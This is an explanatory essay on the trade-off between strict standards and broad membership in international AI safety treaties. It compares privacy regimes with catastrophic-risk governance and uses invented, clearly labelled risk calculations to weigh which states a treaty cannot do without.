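# Strict standards or broad membership in international AI safety treaties

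## What strictness and membership mean in a treaty

An AI safety treaty is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties about how developers on their territory build, test and release AI systems. Its drafters must decide how strict those duties should be and which states need to join. These decisions affect each other because a government that would accept a mild duty may refuse a heavy one, and without that government the treaty may fail to prevent the harm it was written to address.

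Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and sorted the dangers into malicious use and malfunction. The worst malicious uses are cyber attacks and making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The worst malfunction is loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop a system. Some experts think these scenarios could end in human extinction, though Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely or how near they are. The disagreement continued in September 2026. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reported that some researchers, industry figures and politicians were warning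 of global catastrophe, while other experts called this a panic that hides existing harms, such as discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes.

Nobody can measure an AI system's danger directly, so most proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a system falls under a rule. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. More training computation tends to produce a more capable system, and it is easier to detect and count than most other inputs because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. However, the link between computation and capability is only an observed regularity, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

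### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A country that stays outside an AI treaty may therefore host a training run that the treaty forbids, unless the rule has also become part of customary international law, which binds states even if they have not signed the treaty.

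A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which in most large treaties does not yet bind the state. Under Article 18, however, a state that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state agrees to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that arrives after the others have signed can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

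Even then the treaty may not apply, because it must first enter into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by a particular category of states. Such a rule is called a minimum participation clause. If the text sets no condition, the Vienna Convention by default requires every negotiating state to consent first, so any one of them can delay the treaty.

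The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how long these steps can take. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not catastrophic risk. States began signing it in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the Union is not a member state. Two years after the first signatures, the convention is therefore not in force and imposes only the holding duty.

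A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement made when signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the effect of some provisions for that state. A government might, for example, ratify an AI treaty but reserve against inspections of its military laboratories. Reservations are reciprocal, so the other members would not owe that government such inspections either. Drafters can prohibit reservations, and where they don't, the Vienna Convention still rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Allowing reservations can attract more members, but it weakens the rule.

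A state may withdraw from a treaty on the terms the treaty sets. If it sets none, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

According to the United Nations guide, governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations and not taking on obligations. But a declaration can be a treaty if the governments intend it to bind them, as the United Kingdom and China did with their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit is non-binding. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), but it does not legally require signatories to prevent that harm. Some researchers prefer non-binding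 instruments for now because they doubt that states could ratify and implement an AI treaty in the short to medium term.

### Stringency and membership

Stringency, which the literature also calls depth, is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would do without it. Even a harshly worded treaty has no stringency for a state whose own law already demands everything in the text, though it may be stringent for other states.

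One article of the Council of Europe convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and the resulting commitments differ. The European Union declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention's principles to them through its AI Act, passed in 2024. Norway declared that it would apply those principles to private actors directly, and Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures". A binding treaty can still be shallow, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness.

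A treaty can be strict in different ways. Suppose its text includes this rule: "No developer may begin a training run above a stated compute threshold until its national regulator has approved a safety assessment." Negotiators could write very different treaties around that rule.

| What can vary | A looser version | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the standard | Applies above 10^26 FLOP | Applies above 10^23 FLOP |
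| Precision | The assessment must be "appropriate" | The treaty lists the tests and the results that require a refusal |
| Monitoring | Each government reports on itself once a year | Foreign inspectors visit data centres and read the regulator's files |
| Penalties | Members discuss violations at a meeting | A violator loses access to chips or other benefits |

A lower threshold is stricter because it covers more systems. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold is 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 to identify models with systemic risk. A Biden administration executive order required reporting only above 10^26, 100,000 times the lowest proposal.

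Looking only at the level of the standard can also mislead. A treaty with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a vague duty and no inspections could easily change behaviour less than one with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and inspectors on site. A delegation that loses the argument over the threshold may try to recover its freedom by weakening the monitoring article. So calling a draft "strict" isn't very informative unless one says in which respect.

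Membership, also called participation or breadth in the literature, means how many states a treaty binds and which ones. Which states join matters as well as the number, because a treaty with a hundred members would do little about frontier AI if none of them had a large data centre. PauseAI, for instance, would put the United States and China first and the EU next. Signing a treaty does not by itself make a state a member in this sense, so the Council of Europe convention, which has 21 signatories but has not entered into force, has no members yet.

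Under harmonisation, all members adopt the same standard, so every regulator in the invented treaty would run the same tests and refuse approval on the same results. Under mutual recognition, members keep different rules but accept each other's as good enough, so a model approved in one country needs no second approval elsewhere. Either arrangement can be strict or lax. States can harmonise on a very low standard, for example. Mutual recognition depends on some shared idea of what counts as good enough, and one careless regulator can let a dangerous model into every member's market.

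Some mutual recognition may be unavoidable for frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues expect that under an international agreement, AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would have to accept each other's results. The deepest tests need both security-cleared staff and access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may be able to get both only for models developed in its own jurisdiction.

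### The dispute over which to put first

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one global institution or many separate bodies should govern AI. One of their main reasons for caution about a single institution was what they called the breadth versus depth dilemma. They argued that every multilateral agreement trades higher participation against stricter rules. The trade is hardest for a powerful central body, because it needs strong commitments from states that are free to refuse them. Such a body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth", or weaken its rules to gain members.

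Cihon and colleagues expect trouble over AI in particular because the leading developers are in powerful states, which may also be the states most averse to global rules. These states had already resisted agreements on anti-personnel mines and cyberwarfare. If negotiators soften a text to bring in one such state, all the other members get the softer text too, as Cihon and colleagues think happened with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Large memberships can also be slow. They compare tariff talks in 1947, when 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut, with the round that began in 1986, when 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties can't explain the whole difference. But even a fraction of that delay would be serious for a rule whose threshold may need revising every few months.

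Cihon and colleagues see a "critical mass" approach as one possible way to avoid choosing between strict standards and broad membership. They use the term mainly for dividing a subject into separate treaties, although it suggests a large enough group of states going ahead together. For military AI, separate treaties could cover testing standards for autonomous weapons, liability, and limits on their use. Powerful states that would reject the full package might then ratify at least some of the treaties. Cihon and colleagues say only that this "may" achieve both strictness and broad membership, and they don't test it. Whether it would work for frontier AI depends on whether each treaty is useful alone. For example, a duty to stop dangerous training runs is worth much less if the states that accept it have declined the treaty on inspections.

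People who prioritize strict common standards point out that AI harms cross borders. If each country sets its own standards, a developer facing strict rules can move its training run to a country with looser ones, and people everywhere bear the risk from the resulting model. A high common minimum standard removes that option, at least among member countries.

A precise shared rule also addresses rivalry between states, which can lead them to neglect safety. Scholefield and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone. A government that slows its own laboratories will want to know that its rivals have slowed theirs, and that is much easier to check against a precise rule that all of them have accepted. If each side decides for itself what an "appropriate" assessment is, neither can tell cheating from an honest difference of opinion. A shared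 rule would also save developers money, since one set of tests costs less than a dozen, and regulators would not have to duplicate each other's hiring of scarce machine-learning experts.

A strict treaty governs only the states that join it, so reluctant states that stay out can still serve as havens for developers avoiding its rules. Advocates of broad membership add that the states readiest to accept a demanding rule are often those that would have been careful anyway, in which case the treaty changes little. A modest duty, such as reporting large training runs, might prevent more harm if it bound nearly every state able to build frontier systems.

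Supporters of broad membership also argue that it makes a treaty more legitimate. Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI, which leaves many parts of the world without a real role in it. Governments that did not help write a rule have less reason to respect it or to admit the inspectors who enforce it.

Broad membership can also be a first step. Cihon and colleagues note that institutions may add members and strengthen their commitments over time, as the successful regimes on trade and the ozone layer did. A framework convention is designed to allow this, since it sets general duties and leaves the detailed ones to later agreements. The risk is that the later steps never follow. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution can block better efforts if it survives. Governments may also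 be slow to ratify a treaty if they expect its commitments to tighten. Portfolio lists the conference of parties among the possible reasons for slow ratification of the Council of Europe convention, because the conference would begin work once the treaty was in force and could gradually build shared expectations of what members must do.

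## Identify the harm and compare privacy with catastrophic risk

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they often have different harms in mind. Before giving up some strictness to gain a member, a drafter needs to know how that state could harm others from outside the treaty. If it could harm only its own residents, the members lose little by going ahead without it. But if its developers could help someone start a pandemic, or lose control of a system that then spreads, its absence could undo much of what the members achieve.

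### Three ways in which states' efforts combine

Economists treat protection against shared dangers as a public good. A global public good, such as clean air, benefits people in every country, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. Economists had usually assumed that the total supply of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much protection as its smallest contributor provides. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, and the other contributions add nothing.

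Suppose three states put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into a shared protection. The community gets 15 units of protection under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 8 under the best-shot rule. If one state adds an extra unit of effort, it helps under the sum rule whichever state adds it. It helps under the weakest-link rule only if it comes from the state that contributes 2, and under the best-shot rule only if it comes from the state that contributes 8.

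In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to international cooperation, calling the three kinds aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Anomaly's (2009) review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, goes through some of the book's examples. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, and the world can manage it without Monaco or Montenegro because their emissions are so small. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort because one capable country could build a system that protects everyone.

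These differences affect what a treaty has to do. A treaty for an aggregate effort needs enough of the large contributors and some way to limit free riding, in which states benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. A treaty for a weakest-link problem needs every state whose failure could cause the harm, and extra strictness among careful members is wasted while a careless state remains outside. A single best effort may need only one willing country, though others might share the cost. AI safety research is partly a single-best-effort problem. If one country found a reliable way to control advanced systems and published it, developers elsewhere could use it without belonging to any treaty.

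Hirshleifer also found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less, and best-shot goods more, than goods that follow the sum rule. People can leave the work to others if they expect a neighbour to make the best shot, but not if they know that their own lapse will ruin everyone's protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* tested the idea with players who contributed one after another, and the results strongly matched the theory.

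This is mildly encouraging for a treaty on catastrophic risk, but a government has to estimate the payoffs for itself. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, or expects a large advantage from building the most capable system first, it won't see itself as the weak link. Less encouragingly, the theory also implies that a state that can't make its neighbour more careful has little reason to be much more careful than that neighbour, since the extra effort costs money and adds little to its own safety.

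### Privacy and control at the border

Most privacy harm falls on identifiable people, such as a patient whose medical records a company sells or a job applicant rejected because of leaked information. The state where they live can usually protect them by keeping companies that break its rules out of its market and by stopping companies from sending its residents' data to places with weaker protection.

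The European Union uses both in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The law covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, even if the company is based elsewhere and its home government hasn't signed anything. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

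European regulators can act on privacy without a treaty with the United States or China. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In May 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok said it would appeal.

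**Adequacy decisions.** Under the GDPR, a company can send personal data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. That protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, so the country's laws can differ from the EU's but must achieve nearly the same result. This is a strict form of mutual recognition, though often only one side recognises the other. Brazil and the EU, however, recognised each other's protection as adequate on 27 January 2026, creating an area of free data flow that covers about 670 million people, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026). The Commission will review its decision after four years.

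Fifteen other countries and territories already had adequacy decisions by then, including Argentina, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The decision for the United States covers only companies that sign up to a special scheme. Companies transferring data elsewhere generally need other safeguards, such as standard contracts that bind the recipient.

The EU can also withdraw its recognition. In 2015 and 2020 its Court of Justice struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States, in large part because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The current arrangement dates from 2023. Each ruling caused companies legal costs and uncertainty, but data kept crossing the Atlantic under contracts, and the EU didn't have to lower its standard to keep the United States in a common treaty.

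**Convention 108 and Convention 108+.** Convention 108 has much wider membership and milder duties. The Council of Europe opened it for signature on 28 January 1981, as the first binding international agreement on data protection. It has 55 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+*, including countries outside Europe such as Argentina, Mexico and Senegal. Parties must write its principles into national law, including fairness, lawfulness and transparency in handling data. *The Modernized Convention 108* cites the legal scholars Paul de Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou, who attribute the convention's lasting influence partly to its text being simpler and more flexible than the GDPR's.

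A stricter version, Convention 108+, has been open for signature since October 2018. It would, for instance, require companies and public bodies to report serious data breaches to a regulator, and give people rights against important decisions that a computer makes alone. According to the Council of Europe, any state can apply to join, but a committee first assesses whether that state's law meets the standard.

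Convention 108+ is not yet in force. Its original condition was that every party to the old convention had to ratify it. A fallback clause, available since October 2023, lowered the number to 38. When Moldova ratified in May 2026, it became the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), and the organisation's lists of treaty changes for September and October 2026 show no others. (The October list does show some movement on the Council's AI convention. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, which brings it to two of the five ratifications it needs.)

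Stricter standards may explain part of the gap between the old convention's 55 parties and the new one's 34, but the figures don't show how much. States have had 45 years to join the old convention and eight to ratify the new one, and a government that already belongs to a treaty may not treat an amendment as urgent.

The more useful part of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* for a drafter is Article 14, on sending data abroad. A party generally may not block transfers to another party on data protection grounds alone. It may do so, however, if there is a real and serious risk that the transfer would lead to circumvention of the convention, or if the party belongs to a regional organisation with its own harmonised rules. The second exception was useful to the EU, whose members can join the broad treaty and keep the GDPR's stricter export rules. Joining still has some value for countries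 outside the EU that want access to European data because, as the Council of Europe notes, the Commission is to consider membership when it assesses whether a country's data protection is adequate under the GDPR.

**Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules.** This scheme grew out of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It certifies companies, whereas the other regimes judge countries. A company volunteers, an approved body checks its practices against about fifty requirements, and a national regulator can act if the company later breaks its commitments. The organisation that runs the scheme had nine members when it began issuing its own certificates in June 2025: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. A government doesn't have to rewrite its privacy law to take part, which helps explain how the United States could join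 without a general federal privacy law.

| Regime | Who takes part | What it demands | Treatment of data going to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | 55 states | Basic principles in national law | Mostly left to each party |
| Convention 108+ | 34 ratifications, not yet in force | Stronger rights and regulators | Needs an appropriate level of protection |
| GDPR adequacy | The EU and 16 recognised countries and territories | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | Needs contracts or other safeguards |
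| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules | Nine members in June 2025 | Certification of companies that volunteer | The exporting country's own law still applies |

In Japan, privacy regimes of different strictness operate side by side. Japan belongs to APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules system and has had an EU adequacy decision since 2019. To get that decision, it adopted supplementary rules for data from Europe. Under those rules, a Japanese company can't pass European data on to a third country merely because the recipient holds an APEC certificate. The same company can therefore handle two customers' data under different standards, depending on where the data came from.

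Privacy regimes overlap, and the differences between them burden companies. The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) reports that the committee overseeing Convention 108 ordered a study in June 2026 of how the various data transfer tools fit together and where they leave gaps. But the harm from these differences is mostly paperwork and lost trade, and a strict regime can still protect its own people while its neighbours choose looser rules.

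### Differing values

Governments disagree about privacy partly because they want different things from it. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) examined 327 official documents on AI from four international forums. They found that the African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent what it calls digital colonialism, while APEC promotes cross-border data flows because its members want trade. They regard both positions as rational responses to different economic circumstances. A single rule on data exports would conflict with the aim of one of these groups.

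They answer that different rules can do the same job, and call this functional equivalence. On biased algorithms, for example, APEC uses supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union commits to datasets that represent African populations. The evidence for equivalence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from official documents, which record what governments say they want but can't show whether the two approaches reduce bias by similar amounts.

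Countries that agree on privacy principles can still diverge. Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation* (2023) reported that Julie Brill of Microsoft told a conference that year that the United States and the EU had adopted harmonised privacy principles in 1980 and "then went down different paths". Japan may now diverge too. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that Japan's cabinet approved a bill on 6 April 2026 that shifts away from the European model. The bill would let companies use personal data to train AI models without explicit permission if they had a reasonable justification and the risk to individuals was low. The European Commission may then have to decide whether Japanese protection is still essentially equivalent. If it decided that it wasn't, trade would suffer, but Europeans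 would keep their own rules.

Even identical laws may not protect people equally. Theodoros Evgeniou and Ludo Van der Heyden of the business school INSEAD argue that a country can copy another's law without the values that make it work. Enforcement then varies, and a government might adopt foreign rules to attract investment and drop them once its economy is large enough. They conclude that states should agree on goals and values before they try to harmonise anything. Reaching that agreement on privacy could take a very long time.

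It also isn't obvious that states need to. Barrett argues that protecting human rights is a global public good, since people everywhere sympathise with the victims of abuses and so benefit from preventing them. Anomaly rejects this because, if the harm to outsiders lies in knowing about an abuse, covering up a massacre would help them as much as preventing it, and perhaps with less effort. People also disagree about what counts as an abuse. Anomaly concludes that there must be other reasons for acting against rights violations, not that anyone should tolerate them.

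The same reasoning fits privacy fairly well. A strong privacy law in Brazil mainly benefits people in Brazil. Someone in France may care about them and may want France to press for better laws abroad, but a weak Brazilian law doesn't make her own medical records less safe, as long as French law controls where they go.

### Catastrophic risk

Border controls are much less use against the catastrophes that worry the authors of AI treaty proposals. A regulator can keep a company's chatbot out of its market. It can't use the same power to keep out a pathogen that someone in another country designed with an AI system's help, and it would struggle to keep out malicious software or a model that copies itself between computers. (Market access might still persuade a reluctant state to join a treaty, which is a different use of it.)

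A simple formula shows how much an outsider can matter. Suppose each state *i* has some chance *p*ᵢ of causing a global AI catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the states' risks are independent, multiplying these chances together gives the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody does:

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

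The symbol Π means "multiply together for all the states". Suppose three states have frontier developers, and each state carries a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe. These figures are invented and only illustrate the formula. Without a treaty, the chance that all three avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance of at least one.

Negotiators have two drafts. The strict one would attract only states A and B and cut their risk to 0.5% each. The weak one would attract all three states and cut each one's risk to 2%.

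| Invented case | A | B | C | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 79% |
| Strict treaty, C outside | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.9% | 46% |
| Weak treaty, all three inside | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 45% |
| Strict treaty, work moves to C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 8.9% | 61% |
| Weak treaty, C joins but changes nothing | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8.8% | 60% |

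The strict and weak drafts leave almost exactly the same total risk, even though A and B cut their own risk by nine tenths under the strict draft and by three fifths under the weak one. Nearly all the remaining risk under the strict draft comes from C. If A and B reduced their own risk to zero, the total would still be 5%. Persuading C to go from 5% to 4% would achieve about as much as removing all the remaining risk in A and B.

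The strict treaty looks worse if developers respond by moving. Suppose some leave A and B for C, and the extra work there raises C's risk from 5% to 8%. The yearly total is then 8.9%, which is about one and a half times the total under the weak treaty but still lower than with no treaty. C's risk would have to rise above 13.4% before the strict treaty was worse than having none. So the possibility that work will move isn't by itself a reason to reject a narrow treaty.

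The strict treaty could also lower C's risk. If A and B published their safety methods and developers in C adopted some of them, C's risk might fall to 4% without C joining, bringing the total to 5.0%. The weak treaty only works if C does what it has promised. If C joins and carries on as before, the total risk is 8.8%, roughly what it was when work moved under the strict treaty. The weak treaty may therefore do very little to reduce risk if nobody can check whether C complies.

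While the states' risks are small and independent, the total risk is close to their sum. Without a treaty, the sum is 15% and the exact total is 14.3%. Removing a percentage point of risk from any one state therefore helps about as much as removing it from another. This doesn't quite match the common description of catastrophic AI risk as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. C becomes the weak link only after A and B have become much safer.

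The risks may not be independent, though, because developers use similar methods and might all miss the same flaw. Suppose there is only one danger each year, and whenever it is severe enough to overcome a careful state's safeguards, it also overcomes those of every less careful state. The total risk is then the largest of the three individual risks. It is 5% both without a treaty and under the strict treaty, because C hasn't changed, but it falls to 2% under the weak treaty. In this weakest-link case, broad membership is much safer. Nobody knows how much the real risks overlap, so a drafter who relies on numbers like these should try both assumptions.

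The ten-year column assumes that yearly risks stay constant. It shows why irreversibility matters. If a privacy treaty fails for ten years, many people suffer, but governments can study what went wrong and amend the treaty, whereas a global catastrophe might leave nobody able to do so. Starting with a mild treaty and tightening it later is therefore riskier for AI safety than it was for data protection, where the Council of Europe could wait 37 years to open a stricter text for signature.

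Differences in values are less of an obstacle to a common rule on catastrophic risk than to one on privacy. Anomaly says the public goods framework is appealing because it focuses on outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views, and few examples are better than avoiding human extinction. Governments do disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much economic growth or military advantage to give up to prevent it, and these disagreements can keep a state out of a treaty just as effectively as differences in values. But evidence from testing might change a government's view of how likely a disaster is, while it is much less likely to change its view of what privacy is for.

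### Harms that don't fit the contrast

Some privacy harm does cross borders in ways a state can't easily stop. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden quote the United Nations Human Rights Office's finding that spyware, surveillance technology and other new tools "are being misused worldwide". Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone and read its messages. In 2022 the Spanish government announced that someone had used it on the phone of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Neither the GDPR, which applied in Spain, nor the EU's adequacy decision for Israel addressed the problem, because an attacker who breaks into a phone doesn't need access to the Spanish market or a lawful transfer of data.

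Data breaches can involve several countries too. In 2017 attackers stole records on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. They also took information on up to 15 million people in the United Kingdom, which the company stored on computers in the United States. The United States later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. The British regulator fined Equifax £500,000 for failing to protect the data, but it could not get the data back, so some of the loss to the people affected was permanent.

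A treaty with wide membership can create a privacy risk. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which states began signing in Hanoi in 2025, will shape how governments obtain electronic evidence from one another. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) warns of direct consequences for privacy and freedom of expression. It reports that China and Russia have already proposed adding many more offences, and that China's draft includes deliberately spreading false information with AI. As more governments join such a treaty, more of them can ask for a person's data, and some will treat as crimes what others protect as free speech.

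Many AI failures, however, harm people in only one country. Between about 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, using a computerised risk-scoring system to help choose whom to investigate. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But the harm fell on people in the Netherlands, and Dutch courts, journalists and members of parliament were able to expose it. A looser rule in another country would not have put those families at greater risk.

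So the labels "privacy" and "AI safety" are only a rough guide, and it is better to ask how much of a harm reaches other countries. Let *s* be the share of each state's risk that spills over to the residents of every other state, from 0 for a harm that stays within one state to 1 for a global catastrophe. Small risks roughly add, so a resident of A faces a yearly risk of about *p*A + *s*(*p*B + *p*C).

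Suppose that, under the strict draft from the earlier example, work moves to C and raises C's risk to 8%. A resident of A then faces a risk of 0.5% + 8.5%*s* under the strict treaty and 2% + 4%*s* under the weak one. The two are equal when a third of the harm spills over (*s* = 1/3). If only a tenth spills over, as might happen with ordinary misuse of customer data, the resident's risk is 1.35% under the strict treaty and 2.4% under the weak one. If all of it spills over, the risks are 9% and 6% respectively. The one-third threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers, but a threshold will often exist, and spyware could easily be above it while a shop's mailing list is below it.

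This comparison counts only people in the member states. Residents of C do better under the weak treaty at every value of *s*, because only that draft makes their own developers more careful. Anyone who thinks a treaty should protect people whose governments won't protect them has a reason to favour broad membership for privacy too, though that reason is moral rather than one of self-defence.

A single AI treaty could cover harms from both ends of this scale. At the conference that Science|Business reported on, Robert MacDougall of the consultancy Deloitte suggested that countries might refuse to tolerate differences over certain types of AI but readily accept them for others. If a draft puts software that detects benefit fraud in the same article as dangerous training runs, governments will argue about how to run their welfare systems. Some may refuse to join as a result, which would make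 the training runs harder to control.

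## Decide which states the treaty cannot do without

State C in the invented example is a critical state, meaning that its absence alone would defeat the treaty's purpose. Real governments won't easily agree on which states are critical, because a country that others call indispensable can ask for more in return for joining. But a drafter can work out a list in private before negotiations begin.

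### Listing the critical states

A state is critical if people there could still cause the harm before the treaty comes up for revision, even if every other state joins and complies. How likely that harm must be for the state to count as critical depends on how much risk the members will tolerate. Suppose they want to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe at or below 3%, and that states A, B and C each carry a risk of 0.5% inside the treaty. If C stays out and its risk remains at 5%, the total is 5.9%, so C is critical. State D hosts data centres but has no frontier developers. Its risk is 0.5% outside the treaty and almost nothing inside. If only D stays out, the total is about 2%, so the treaty can do without it.

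Now suppose there are six states like D. If all six stay out, the total is 4.4%, which is too high. The treaty can do without any three of them but not four. A drafter who tests countries only one at a time will miss this limit.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real countries. It is easier to list what a frontier system needs and trace where each part comes from.

| What to ask | Main places | What could happen if they stayed out |
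|---|---|---|
| Who trains frontier AI? | United States, China | Developers carry on with forbidden training |
| Who makes the chips? | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | Chips reach developers outside the treaty |
| Who makes the chip-making machines? | Netherlands, Japan, United States | An outsider builds its own advanced chip industry |
| Who hosts large data centres? | United States, China, increasingly the Gulf states and South-East Asia | Training moves there |
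| Who could catch up soon? | Rich states with engineers, electricity and access to chips | A new critical state appears |

The United States and China are critical to any treaty that limits frontier training. States that supply chipmaking equipment are harder to judge. The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Dutch membership would matter more if China stayed outside the treaty, because the other members would then depend heavily on the Dutch continuing to refuse. That dependence may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

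Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to any treaty that let Taiwan join as a state. Drafters have found ways around this legal problem before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites although Taiwan isn't a member. An AI treaty would probably need a similar arrangement.

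Data centres complicate the list because a developer can rent computers in another country, so a country with no AI developers of its own might host a training run that matters to everyone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had found, and China 15%. Its survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Chinese companies also use American chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

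WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that President Trump said on 20 November he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he carried this out, more of the world's computing power would come under a single government, which would make a treaty easier to police but even more dependent on American membership.

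### How soon the list goes out of date

A state that can't build a dangerous system today may be able to next year. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Trump gave a larger figure in September, telling reporters, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Epoch's estimate is the better guide, because Trump didn't say how the lead was measured and was explaining why he didn't want to share American technology.

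Suppose the United States and its allies agreed to stop at the level their developers had already reached, and China did not join. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would reach the same level in about seven months. After that, the treaty would no longer keep the most dangerous systems from being built, because developers outside it would build them.

The treaty would also need time to take effect. The landmine treaty, which was quick for a large treaty, took 15 months from opening for signature to entering into force. At that speed, an AI treaty without China would take effect eight months after Chinese developers had caught up. Even if Trump's upper figure is right, the treaty would be useful for only three months.

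A small treaty therefore lasts about as long as the most advanced country outside it takes to catch up. If China joined, the treaty would last until the next country caught up. Adding ten countries with no prospect of training a frontier model wouldn't make it last longer, though including them might be worthwhile for other reasons.

The measured lag could overstate or understate how long a treaty would last. Followers learn from leaders by reading their research and training on their models' answers, so if the leaders stopped, the followers might take much longer to overtake them than to catch up. They may also depend on chips from treaty members. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, a treaty that included all the main chip suppliers could last much longer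 than seven months.

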